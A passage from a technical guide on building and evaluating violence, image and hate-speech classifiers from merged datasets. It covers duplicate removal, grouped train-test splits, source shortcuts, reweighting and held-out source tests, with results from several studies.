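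*FuseMamba-VD* applied this method to every pair of training and test videos in a combination of four violence datasets and found that one test video from Real-Life Violence Situations was identical to a training video from RWF-2000. Both datasets draw on YouTube. Senadeera and colleagues describe the RWF-2000 split as thoroughly checked for leakage, but a check within one dataset can't find a copy in another.

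One duplicated video hardly affects a score, but other collections have far more copies. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a collection of 128 standard datasets of measurements taken over time. In 17 of them, at least one test item had an exact copy in the training set. In the worst dataset it names, 67 of 180 test items (37%) had one. As far as the audit could establish, neither the archive's curators nor the data's donors had ever checked systematically for duplicates.

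*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. It recommends removing leaked images from the training set or, if that isn't possible, from the test set. Removing them from the training set leaves the published test set intact, so new scores remain comparable with old ones. *FuseMamba-VD* removed its duplicate from the test set instead, so its test set differs from the published one by only one video.

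When merging copies, the builder should keep each copy's provenance record, because the copies may have different licences and a person who asks for a video's removal needs every version deleted.

### When copies have different labels

Edman and colleagues used simple rules to remove duplicates from their English hate-speech corpus:

- If the text and label were the same, they kept one copy.
- If one dataset gave the same text conflicting labels, they removed both copies. Most of these cases came from ToxiCR, a dataset of comments on computer code.
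- If two datasets disagreed, they temporarily reduced the labels to harmful and harmless. If the labels still differed, they kept the "hateful or offensive" one.

In total they removed 25,147 examples, or 3.73%, which left 649,761. The rule for disagreements between datasets affected only 75 examples, or 0.01%.

That rule assumes the team that labelled the text harmful was right. This is reasonable if missing hate is worse than flagging harmless text, but it adds false positives if one source labels too strictly. It also ignores how many people judged each copy, so one annotator's "offensive" label can override "not hateful" labels from five annotators.

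The rule also treats some compatible labels as conflicts. A crude insult can be offensive under one dataset's rules and not hateful under another's, and compilers have to choose between these labels only if their corpus uses a single harmful label. Edman and colleagues kept the datasets' original labels largely unchanged and named the possible categories in their classification questions, so their model could have learned both answers.

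The choice can hardly have affected the model, since it concerned only 75 of 649,761 examples. But relabelling those 75 would have taken less than four hours, with three votes on each and a minute per vote. In a corpus with thousands of conflicts, a builder could relabel a sample first to see which source is usually right.

Edman and colleagues compared only exact copies, so the small number of conflicts they found doesn't show that the datasets agree. They acknowledge that similar sentences with different labels are harder to find. They describe removing duplicates from the training data but don't mention comparing the training texts with the nine test sets.

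### Keeping related items on one side

Some items are related without being copies. Frames from one video show the same people, room and lighting. If a builder splits frames at random, with 80% for training, a video with ten frames has an 89% chance of appearing on both sides:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰ = 0.89

If frames from one video appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise a test frame by background details such as a sofa. Reposts cause the same problem, even when somebody has added a caption or cut out part of the video. Files linked in either way, directly or through other files, should therefore form one group and stay in the same split. For example, if source A has frames from a video and source B has a repost of it, all the frames and the repost belong in one group.

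Posts by one author share favourite phrases, topics and spelling mistakes. The dataset by Talat and Hovy is an extreme case of a few authors writing most of the abusive posts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that two authors wrote more than 70% of its sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of its racist ones. On a random train-test split, a classifier can score well by recognising these three people's styles.

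Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reproduced two systems that scored above 90% F1 on the same dataset and found a mistake in each. One had learned its numerical representation of words from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated tweets from the rare classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. Correcting these mistakes reduced F1 to below 80%. When the test set contained only tweets by users absent from the training set, macro-averaged F1 fell below 44%.

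Part of that last drop may also occur because so few people write most of the hateful tweets that putting all their tweets on one side of the split leaves few hateful examples on the other. A grouped split reveals this problem but can't fix it, because the corpus needs more authors. Arango and colleagues added hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset and, according to *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), allowed each user at most 250 tweets per class. Classifiers trained on the revised dataset performed better on other data.

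Many datasets don't include the information needed to group posts by author. The organisers of one hate-speech competition refused to tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author, citing privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language. Random author numbers would allow this grouping and reveal less than usernames.

If a dataset has no author numbers, its builder can group posts with similar content and keep whole groups out of training. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) tested such splits on Reddit posts and HateXplain, and the models' performance fell on both. These splits test whether a classifier can handle unfamiliar content, but one author's posts on different topics may still end up in both the training and test sets.

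The right grouping depends on what the classifier is for. A program that detects new fights needs a test set of unseen videos, while one that recognises re-uploads needs new copies of videos it has already seen. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* makes the same distinction for recordings of people, and found that 65 of the 128 datasets lacked the information needed to check their splits.

### A classifier that knows only the source

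A corpus can have no duplicates and a careful split, and still let a classifier succeed through a source shortcut. Suppose two sources each supply 1,000 clips. Source A is 90% violent and source B is 10% violent. A program ignores what happens in the clips, calls everything from A violent and calls everything from B harmless:

| | Violent clips | Harmless clips | Program's answer | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
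| Source A | 900 | 100 | Always "violent" | 900 |
| Source B | 100 | 900 | Always "harmless" | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1,800 of 2,000 |

On a random split, this program has an expected accuracy of 90%. On a test set from either source with equal numbers of violent and harmless clips, it scores 50%, because it gives every clip from that source the same answer.

Choosing a different measure may not expose the problem. The program's ROC-AUC is 0.90 on the combined clips but 0.50 within each source. Reporting accuracy separately for each source doesn't help either, because the program is 90% accurate on both A and B as long as the test clips keep their original proportions.

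Real classifiers usually combine such a shortcut with some evidence of violence, so they score above 50% on a balanced set but tend to miss violence in B and raise false alarms in A.

### What reveals the source

#### Resolution and compression

Resizing every image to the same dimensions doesn't hide its original size. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trained models to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. Even with all the images resized to the same dimensions, the models were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

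To find out why, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures that showed nothing recognisable. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, the models assigned between 746 and 831 to the collection in which that size was most common. Resizing an image leaves slight patterns in its pixels, and the models had learned to recognise them. Models trained only on the difference between an original image and its resized version did even better, at 88% to 89%.

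Shrinking all images to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarging them to 224 × 224 reduced accuracy to about 70%, which is still far above chance. Shrinking also destroys fine detail, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of resizing.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than such scores suggest. When they grouped images by content without using the source names, the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time. But a simple classifier trained on the same content features identified the source 67% of the time, so the features still contained clues to the source. Dataset builders can weaken traces of resizing by reprocessing the images, but they can't remove differences in content that way.

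Compression and camera type can also show which source a file came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that brightness and texture revealed the source of chest X-rays more than anatomy did. Violence datasets have similar clues, such as the blocky picture of a cheap security camera or the black bars around a film.

#### Logos, sound and vocabulary

A broadcaster's logo, a website's watermark or a clock in the corner can identify a video's source, even if it covers only a few pixels. So can a constant hum, a music track or complete silence in the audio. Clip length can also identify a source that cut all its videos to five seconds.

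In text, the clues include hashtags, forum slang and the topics the dataset's creators searched for. Wiegand and colleagues found that words such as "football" and "commentator" occurred almost exclusively in the abusive tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset, because the dataset included many sexist remarks about women in sport. They trained a classifier on the dataset and gave it 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

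They found the suspicious words by calculating pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [P(word and abuse) / (P(word) × P(abuse))]

A high value means that the word occurs in abusive posts more often than expected by chance. A builder can replace "abuse" with a source's name to find the words that identify that source. Words that score highly for both a source and a label are worth checking.

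Instructions can also reveal which dataset an example came from. Edman and colleagues warn that this happens when a language model is always given the same guidelines with one dataset, and they suggest paraphrasing the guidelines.

### Testing for a source shortcut

#### Train a model to name the source

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced this test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Using only cropped images of cars from five datasets, they found that a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One dataset favoured side views and another racing cars.

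*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the game with newer collections and models. The main model reached 84.7% accuracy on three collections, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%, according to Saleknia and Sabokrou. People who look through samples from two sources are therefore likely to miss clues that a model can use.

For an aggregated corpus, the builder should run this test separately on violent and harmless clips. Otherwise, a model could identify the source in the two-source example 90% of the time just by detecting violence. A high score within each class shows that the clips contain clues to their source, but not that the harm classifier uses them.

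#### Score each source separately

For each source, the builder should report recall and the share of harmless items flagged, or test on equal numbers from each class. ROC-AUC within each source also works. If these figures are much worse than those for the combined test set, the classifier probably relies on the source. Ten harmless test items from a source are too few for a reliable estimate, so the test set needs enough of both classes from every source.

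#### Compare with a source-only baseline

The best accuracy that a program can achieve from the source alone is:

source-only accuracy = sum over sources of (source's share of items × share of its larger class)

If "offensive" counts as hate in the corpus that combines Davidson's tweets with Measuring Hate Speech, always choosing the more common label gives 52% accuracy. Choosing the more common label within each source raises this to 77%. A classifier with 80% accuracy would therefore be only slightly better than a program that uses the source and ignores the text.

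If "offensive" counts as "not hate", knowing the source doesn't improve accuracy. "Not hate" is the larger class in both datasets, so the source-only baseline always predicts it and scores 82%, the same as the majority-class baseline. But the source-only ROC-AUC is 0.66, well above the 0.50 expected by chance, because a comment from Measuring Hate Speech is more likely to be hateful than one of Davidson's tweets. The source-only baseline therefore needs both accuracy and ROC-AUC.

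A builder can also check for shortcuts by training a program only on clues that shouldn't matter, such as file size, clip length and the presence of sound. If the program can use such clues to predict the label "violence" better than chance, the corpus has a shortcut. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a similar test for images. Researchers cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image and trained classifiers on the patches alone. The classifiers beat chance on every dataset tested, although the patches showed nothing a person could interpret.

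### Balancing, reweighting and removing cues

The remedies have different costs in the two-source example:

| Remedy | Clips available for training | Main drawback |
|---|---:|---|
| Discard clips until each source has equal classes | 400 | Loses 80% of the corpus |
| Collect the missing clips for each source | 3,600 | Needs 800 new harmless clips for A and 800 violent ones for B |
| Reweight the existing clips | 2,000 | Relies heavily on 200 clips |
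| Remove cues | 2,000 | Can leave other cues and destroy evidence |

#### Balancing classes within sources

Balancing the sources so that each has the same share of violent clips removes the link between source and label, even if the classes are unequal. This works even for clues to the source that nobody has noticed. Balancing only the corpus as a whole doesn't help, since the example already has 1,000 clips in each class and the link is still there.

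Collecting more clips is better than discarding existing ones if the new clips come from the same source as the old ones. Torralba and Efros recommend adding harmless examples from other datasets. They found that detection scores for cars and people fell by 15% to 22% on three of six datasets when the test included such examples. But in an aggregated corpus, a source that supplies only harmless clips creates a new shortcut, so it should supply some violent ones too.

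For text, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain the suspicious words, such as ordinary tweets about football. This keeps "football" in the data but stops the classifier from using it as a sign of abuse. The new posts should come from the same platform and period as the old ones.

#### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every clip but changes how much each one counts in training:

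weight = label's share of the whole corpus / label's share of the source

In source A, a violent clip gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and a harmless one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Violent and harmless clips then have the same total weight in each source, and a program that uses only the source to classify clips has a weighted accuracy of 50%.

The 200 clips with a weight of 5 now make up half of the total weight. A label error in one of them counts nine times as much as an error in an ordinary clip, and a large model may memorise them. A standard estimate of how much information weighted data contains is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here it is 720, so the 2,000 clips contain about as much information as 720 equally weighted ones.

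Saleknia and Sabokrou mention two automated alternatives. REPAIR learns a weight for each example, and AFLite removes the examples that a simple model finds easiest to predict. AFLite could also discard fights that are easy to predict because the violence is obvious, so a person should check what it removes.

#### Removing cues

Cropping out logos, muting the sound and compressing all files in the same way take little work, but each removes only one clue to a file's source. They can also remove evidence, since a scream may be the best sign of an assault that happens off camera.

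When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from Talat and Hovy's tweets, F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. The lower score doesn't justify restoring the words, because they would cause false alarms on other datasets. But the builder has to find such words first, and Wiegand and colleagues say their own list was incomplete.

Adversarial training is meant to remove clues to the source automatically. A second model learns to predict the source from the classifier's internal features, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. In the two-source example, violence itself predicts the source, so hiding the source could also make the classifier worse at detecting violence. The method is therefore safer after balancing or reweighting the data.

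In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) trained a model with one set of weights shared by all datasets and a separate set for each dataset's peculiarities. They found that accounting for these differences helped when combining datasets. The method needs each item's source dataset, which is another reason to keep the source name in the provenance record.

For most builders, the best approach is to collect the missing clips first, then reweight any remaining imbalance and remove obvious cues such as logos. Reweighting can't help with a source like CCTV-Fights, which has no harmless clips. Builders should then repeat the tests, because a classifier that can no longer use logos may use differences in compression instead.

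## Testing violence and image classifiers on unseen sources

Balancing the sources and removing obvious cues makes a classifier less likely to use the source as a shortcut, but it can still fail on footage from a camera or website that the corpus doesn't cover. Testing it on a source held out of training estimates how badly it fails. The VSD2014 benchmark, used in *Violence Detection in Videos* (2021), already tests classifiers this way, on eight Hollywood films and separately on 86 YouTube videos, the "Generalization" subset.

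### Running a held-out source test

1. Remove copies across all the sources and fix the label mapping.
2. Set one whole source aside. Don't use it to decide when to stop training, which version of the model to keep or where to put the threshold. Make those decisions on held-back items from the other sources.
3. Train on the other sources, then test on their held-back items and on the held-out source.
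4. Train the same kind of model on the held-out source alone and test it on held-back items from that source. This "home" score shows how difficult the source is for a model that has seen similar items.
5. Report recall, the share of harmless items flagged and ROC-AUC for each test.
6. Repeat the procedure with each source held out in turn, and train each model several times from different random starting points.
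7. Relabel a sample of the held-out source under the training rules, to find out how much of any drop comes from different definitions.

The builder can then train the final classifier on all the sources. Its score on a new source should be roughly in the range of the held-out scores, but a corpus of three sources gives only three scores, and the score on the next source may be lower than all of them. If several sources come from YouTube, holding them all out together at least once is a useful test of the classifier on a new platform.

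### Changes in the items and changes in the labels

A classifier can score lower on an unseen source because the items look different, which statisticians call covariate shift, or because the same item would get a different label, which they call outcome shift.

Relabelling separates the two. Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of held-back clips from its training sources, whose rules exclude sport. On 400 clips from an unseen source, it is right on 284, or 71%. Three people relabel the 400 clips under the training rules, without seeing the original labels, and change 48 boxing clips from "violence" to "harmless". The classifier had called all 48 harmless, so it is now right on 332 clips, or 83%:

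total drop (92 − 71 = 21 points) = change in the items (92 − 83 = 9 points) + change in the labels (83 − 71 = 12 points)

More footage from similar cameras might recover some of the 9 points, but it would not recover any of the other 12, which depend on whether boxing should count as violence.

Some of the 12 points may come from careless annotation rather than a different rule, because the new labels also correct ordinary errors. The relabellers may also be stricter or more lenient than the people who labelled the training data, which would skew the split. To check this, they should also relabel some held-back clips from the training sources, and the builder should use those labels for the home score.

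Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimate the split statistically, without relabelling. They divide a drop in performance into three parts, each with its own remedy:

| Cause of the drop | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The new source has more of the items that were already difficult | Give similar training items more weight |
| Similar items have different labels | Collect new labels, or give the model information that explains the difference |
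| The new source has items that were rare or absent in training | Collect and label such items |

One way to find comparable items is to train a program to tell the two sources apart and concentrate on items that it can't confidently assign to either. Few items would qualify in violence datasets, because resolution or compression often reveals the source. Relabelling doesn't need the sources to overlap, because each item gets a label under both sets of rules.

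*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rules alone can matter. The study used 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed all of them, while the strictest, which banned even a kiss, classed 59% as unsafe. The team then trained a vision-language model on labels from one policy at a time and tested it under all five, giving it the text of the relevant policy each time.

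After ordinary fine-tuning on the permissive policy, the model labelled every image safe, so its F1 was zero under the other four policies. After fine-tuning on the strictest policy, it reached an F1 of 84% under that policy, but it flagged 59% of the images when the policy allowed them all. The untrained model had flagged 53%, so it was already over-flagging before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning didn't fix this. The 84% is also only 10 points higher than the score a program would get under the strictest policy by flagging every image.

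### Three violence datasets in seven combinations

In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) tested violence classifiers on video sources held out of training. They used 6,105 clips from SCVD, RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations. Every model processed each frame with the same small image network, MobileNetV2. To combine the frames, each model used an LSTM, which reads them in order; a BiLSTM, which reads them in both directions; or a temporal convolutional network, which detects patterns across neighbouring frames. The team trained each type of model on every combination of the datasets and did not use the unseen sources to make any decisions about training.

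The ranges below cover the three model types:

| Training data | Accuracy on held-back clips | On unseen SCVD | On unseen RWF-2000 | On unseen Real-Life Violence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SCVD | 99% | – | 64–67% | 63–70% |
| RWF-2000 | 79–83% | 66–68% | – | 66–72% |
| Real-Life Violence | 96–97% | 58–63% | 60–62% | – |
| SCVD and RWF-2000 | 89–90% | – | – | 77–79% |
| SCVD and Real-Life Violence | 98% | – | 67–68% | – |
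| RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence | 89–90% | 69–74% | – | – |
| All three | 92–94% | – | – | – |

The 98% score alone overstates how well the models trained on SCVD and Real-Life Violence work on footage from other sources. They reached about 67% on RWF-2000, where half the clips are violent and guessing would give 50%.

The dataset with the lowest accuracy doesn't necessarily show the biggest drop when a model is trained on other sources. The BiLSTM's accuracy on RWF-2000 fell 16 points, from 83% when it was trained on that dataset to 67% when it was trained on the other two. The drop was 19 points for Real-Life Violence and 26 for SCVD. RWF-2000 is difficult even for models trained on it, perhaps because many of its harmless clips show the same place just before or after the violence. SCVD is easy for a model trained on it but much harder for one that hasn't seen it.

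These losses probably come from differences in both labels and content. RWF-2000's violent class includes robberies and explosions, which another dataset's annotators might not count as violence. The content differs too, because RWF-2000 includes shootings, while a model trained on SCVD without its weaponized class has no examples of armed violence. Nobody relabelled the clips, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

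#### How the pooled score hides RWF-2000

When the team trained on all three datasets, the BiLSTM reached 93.5% on the combined test clips. Splitting that figure by source gives a different picture:

| Source | Test clips | Accuracy | Approximate errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCVD | 321 | 99.4% | 2 |
| RWF-2000 | 297 | 82.8% | 51 |
| Real-Life Violence | 300 | 97.7% | 7 |
| Combined | 918 | 93.5% | 60 |

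RWF-2000 supplied about a third of the clips and 85% of the errors. The pooled score is an average over all clips, so it also depends on how many clips each source contributes. With three times as many clips from RWF-2000, the same classifier would have scored about 89%. A builder should therefore publish the score for the source where the classifier did worst beside the pooled score.

An average can hide weaknesses within a source too. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That small overall change may hide a large drop for some patients. Their method searches for subgroups above a size chosen in advance where the drop is larger than a chosen tolerance. For violence detection, the subgroups could be night footage, crowds or clips from one type of camera.

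#### What mixing improved

Adding a second training source helped on unseen data. Compared with the better of the two single-source models, the BiLSTM gained 8 points on Real-Life Violence, 6 on SCVD and 3 on RWF-2000. Some of this gain may come from having more clips rather than more variety. A fairer comparison would keep the number of training clips the same, for example by comparing a model trained on 800 clips from each of two sources with one trained on 1,600 clips from a single source.

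Mixing datasets hardly changed the scores on sources already in the training data. The BiLSTM scored 82.8% on RWF-2000 whether it trained on that dataset alone or on all three. Still, one model that does about as well as three separate ones is useful. The biggest gain on RWF-2000 came from including its own clips in training, which raised accuracy from 67% to 83%. So a builder who knows where the classifier will run should label some footage from there before adding another public dataset.

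The models in this study are small, and larger ones score higher on datasets they were trained on. *FuseMamba-VD* reports 95.85% accuracy on the combined test clips of RWF-2000, Real-Life Violence and two smaller datasets, but its model was trained on clips from all four. RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence supplied 87% of the test clips. The paper also reports accuracy on each dataset, from 89.23% on VioPeru, which comes from municipal cameras in Peru, to 99.75% on Real-Life Violence. Weighted by the number of test clips, these average about 96.6%, so they don't appear to be a breakdown of the 95.85%.

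The same kind of model reached only 74% when the team trained and tested it on DVD, a newer dataset cut from 344 long videos. Always answering "non-violent" would have scored 58%. The 95.85% therefore depends a good deal on the choice of datasets, and holding out VioPeru as a test source would have been informative. A larger model alone may not close the gap. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* warns that more advanced models could become better at exploiting the differences between datasets.

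### Missed violence and misplaced thresholds

A classifier with low accuracy on an unseen source may still have learned something useful. After training on SCVD, Coşkun and colleagues' BiLSTM classified only 63% of Real-Life Violence clips correctly, but its ROC-AUC was 0.84. It usually scored violent clips higher than harmless ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new source.

The problem was worse in an earlier test on public transport. Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Violence*, filmed ten actors on a moving bus and cut the footage into 1,400 short clips, half of them violent. They trained six kinds of classifier without any of the bus footage, each on colour frames and on the differences between frames. The versions trained on RWF-2000 missed between 83% and 99% of the violent clips and flagged fewer than 3% of the harmless ones. Their accuracy was 50% to 59%, but the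 best ROC-AUC was 0.79, so an operator could have caught far more violence by lowering the threshold, though with more false alarms.

The smallest training set gave the best results in this test. The SlowFast classifier had an ROC-AUC of 0.90 after training on Surveillance Camera Fight, which has 300 clips, but 0.78 after RWF-2000 and 0.68 after Real-Life Violence, which have 2,000 each. Clip length may be one reason, since the bus clips last less than two seconds, closer to the two or three seconds in Surveillance Camera Fight than to the five in RWF-2000.

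The bus test also mixes both kinds of change. Its violent class includes stealing from a passenger and tearing out equipment, which a model trained on fights may not flag. Its harmless clips show people sitting, standing or walking, so a crowded bus where passengers push past one another would probably cause more false alarms.

To adjust a threshold, a builder can label a few hundred items from the new source, choose the threshold on half of them and test on the other half. The builder should report scores with both the original and the adjusted threshold, because the adjusted score no longer measures performance on a completely unseen source. No threshold will help much if the ROC-AUC is also low, as it was for one model trained on Real-Life Violence and tested on SCVD, which scored 0.64.

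#### Large gains from smoothing

Another option for long videos is to use neighbouring frames to correct isolated mistakes. Rendón-Segador, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo (2024) tried this in *Transformer and Adaptive Threshold Sliding Window for Improving Violence Detection in Videos* with CrimeNet, their classifier for individual frames. CrimeNet scored almost 100% on each of ten datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its reported ROC-AUC fell to between 70% and 81% on other datasets. Most of its errors were missed violence.

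A simple rule that labelled all the frames in a group of 100 as violent if 30% were flagged raised the cross-dataset scores to 88–91%. A second model that learned when to change a group's label raised them to 89–95%. Most of the improvement therefore came from grouping the frames, which takes little computation.

The other systems in the paper's comparison score 87% to 88% on UCF-Crime, so CrimeNet's 99.98% may reflect an easier test, for example one with frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. The paper also reports ROC-AUC for film excerpts without any violence, where the measure is undefined because there are no violent frames to rank. Each of these reported values adds up to 100% with its error rate, so the values are probably accuracies. Smoothing is still worth trying, but a builder should measure the gain on their own data.

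### Real and generated images in UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether classifiers trained on photographs can recognise the same content in AI-generated images. Its 12,932 images came from searches for 158 terms related to sex, violence, hate and eight other categories, with 5,815 from LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of generated images.

Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify, and a third voted when they disagreed. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.47). They excluded 2,786 images that they couldn't classify, such as those that were blurry or had illegible text. This removed 13% of the real images but 29% of the generated ones, so the test is probably easier than real use, particularly for generated images.

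The table shows F1 for sexual images:

| Classifier | What it learned from | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NudeNet | Real images | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| NSFW_Detector | Real images from LAION-400M | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| SD_Filter, built into Stable Diffusion | A list of sensitive concepts | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| LLaVA | General images and text | 67.4% | 86.6% |
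| GPT-4V | General images and text | 86.6% | 82.7% |

NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did better on them. This suggests that the generated images weren't simply harder to classify. But training data can't fully explain the results, because LLaVA, a general-purpose model, improved even more than MultiHeaded on the generated images. NSFW_Detector may also have had an advantage on the real images, because LAION-400M and LAION-5B come from the same organisation and were both collected from the web.

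Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the missed images looked like paintings or combined several pictures in a grid. To test whether this caused the errors, they took real images that the classifiers had recognised, redrew them in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and rearranged them into grids. They discarded variations whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally recognised fewer variations as the style became stronger or the grid larger.

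This directly tests the effect of a change in appearance, because the content and the label stayed the same. But the test was small, and it started with images the classifiers had got right, so their accuracy could only fall.

#### A better home score with worse transfer

The team also trained new classifiers on the dataset and tested them on five outside datasets. Linear probing adds a small trained layer to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Prompt learning instead adjusts the text side of the comparison. PerspectiveVision is a version of LLaVA that the team fine-tuned.

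| Method | F1 on held-back UnsafeBench images | Mean F1 on five outside datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear probing | 85.9% | 70.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Prompt learning | 68.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4V, without this training | 71.7% | 78.9% |

The means in this table give each dataset equal weight, and some are lower than the averages in the paper. Linear probing was the best method on data from its training source but the worst on unseen sources, so choosing a classifier only by its scores on the training source would have led to the wrong choice.

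The mean also combines very different scores. PerspectiveVision scored 98.6% on images from NudeNet but 55.7% on SMID, a collection of images rated for morality, in which "morally negative" covers much more than nudity or violence. Much of the drop on SMID could therefore come from the difference in labels. Abuse images have since been found in NudeNet, so the test on that dataset should not be repeated.

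### Image moderation results from 2025 and 2026

The scores of the 2024 classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, and most of the Lexica images came from a single generator, Stable Diffusion. But newer classifiers have the same trouble with unseen sources. Piao and colleagues tested several on UnsafeBench and on LlavaGuardBench, whose creators also built the QwenGuard classifiers:

| Model | LlavaGuardBench | UnsafeBench |
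|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without special safety training | 57.1% | 41.7% |
| QwenGuard-7B, fine-tuned on LlavaGuard data | 84.6% | 43.6% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL, reinforcement learning on the same data | 71.8% | 62.4% |

QwenGuard-7B was 27 points ahead of the general model on its home benchmark but only 2 points ahead on UnsafeBench. SafeGuard-VL-RL was trained on the same images using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It scored somewhat lower than QwenGuard-7B on the home benchmark but much higher on UnsafeBench, so the training method matters as well as the data. UnsafeBench has no written policy, so the team supplied OpenAI's content policy. QwenGuard-7B was therefore tested with new rules as well as new images, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to its smaller lead.

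The team's best model, which was first trained to describe about 100,000 unsafe images from the internet, scored 72.2% on UnsafeBench overall and 89% on sexual images. The overall score is close to GPT-4V's 70.9% in 2024, although the two averages cover slightly different categories. Newer classifiers aren't always better. Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 72.9% on sexual images, below the 78.5% that Stable Diffusion's old filter scored on real and generated images together. The comparison includes no recent large commercial model, so it doesn't establish the best score possible in 2026.

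*SafeVision* (2025) introduces a large dataset built from existing collections and acknowledges that its sources are not very diverse. It adds a harder test set of 2,863 new images, collected and labelled by hand, of which 650 are real and 2,213 were generated by several models. Because 77% of the images are generated, a single score would mostly reflect performance on generated images, so users should report results for real and generated images separately.

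*Omni-UBench* (2026) combines material from 37 benchmarks of text, images, audio and video. One of its tests replaces the picture with a blank image, or the sound with silence, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. If a classifier flags a request with a blank image just as confidently as the original, it is probably reacting to the words. A builder can add this check to a held-out source test with almost no extra work. But a benchmark made from existing datasets only tests a classifier on unseen sources if the classifier wasn't trained on those datasets.

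### Pornographic video and violent audio

None of these studies tested a pornography-video classifier on an unseen dataset or measured how well violent-sound detectors transfer, though other studies may have. The results for still images and silent clips are a poor substitute for such tests. A video classifier can use movement and the order of scenes, which NudeNet's results don't cover, and microphone quality may affect an audio classifier as much as resolution affects a video one.

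Audio classifiers are hard to test on unseen sources partly because few violence datasets include sound. *Aligning First, Then Fusing* (2025) describes XD-Violence as the only large public dataset for detecting violence from several modalities. Rendón-Segador and colleagues compared eleven violence datasets, of which only four have sound: XD-Violence, UCF-Crime, NTU CCTV-Fights and a film dataset from 2013. *DMPat-based SOXFE* mentions an audio classifier that reached about 90% accuracy on 1,444 examples from YouTube. Its creators tested it on each recording after training it on the others, which shows that it can handle a new recording but leaves open whether it can handle a new source.

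As a first test of audio, a builder could train a classifier on the soundtracks of XD-Violence and run it on those of UCF-Crime. *Open-Vocabulary Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) used this pair for a cross-dataset test of video and notes that the two datasets share some categories but come from completely different sources. The builder would need to compare only the shared categories, leave out silent files and listen to a sample to check that the violence is audible.

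Testing a pornographic video classifier on an unseen source would require two collections with no videos in common. The people who already hold restricted collections could run this test without making new copies. Until somebody does, a high score on held-out videos from one collection is weak evidence that a classifier will work on another.

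## Testing hate and toxicity classifiers across platforms

Many cross-dataset tests of hate-speech classifiers use only Twitter data, so a drop in the score may come from a change in topic, year or definition of hate rather than a change in platform.

### Thirteen datasets of tweets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, collected 13 datasets and reduced their labels to hate and not hate. They removed near-duplicates and everything that was not an English tweet, which left 83,230 tweets. The datasets therefore shared a platform and a language but differed in topics, years and labelling rules.

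They fine-tuned four language models on single datasets and on all the data together, and tested each version on 12 of the datasets. To separate variety from quantity, they also trained each model on a mixed sample no bigger than the best single dataset, which meant between 1,146 and 5,290 tweets. The table shows macro-averaged F1, averaged over the 12 test sets:

| Language model | Best single dataset | Mix of equal size | All the data |
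|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERTweet | 58.3% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| TimeLMs | 61.0% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 62.8% | 69.7% |
| BERT | 57.2% | 61.4% | 67.9% |

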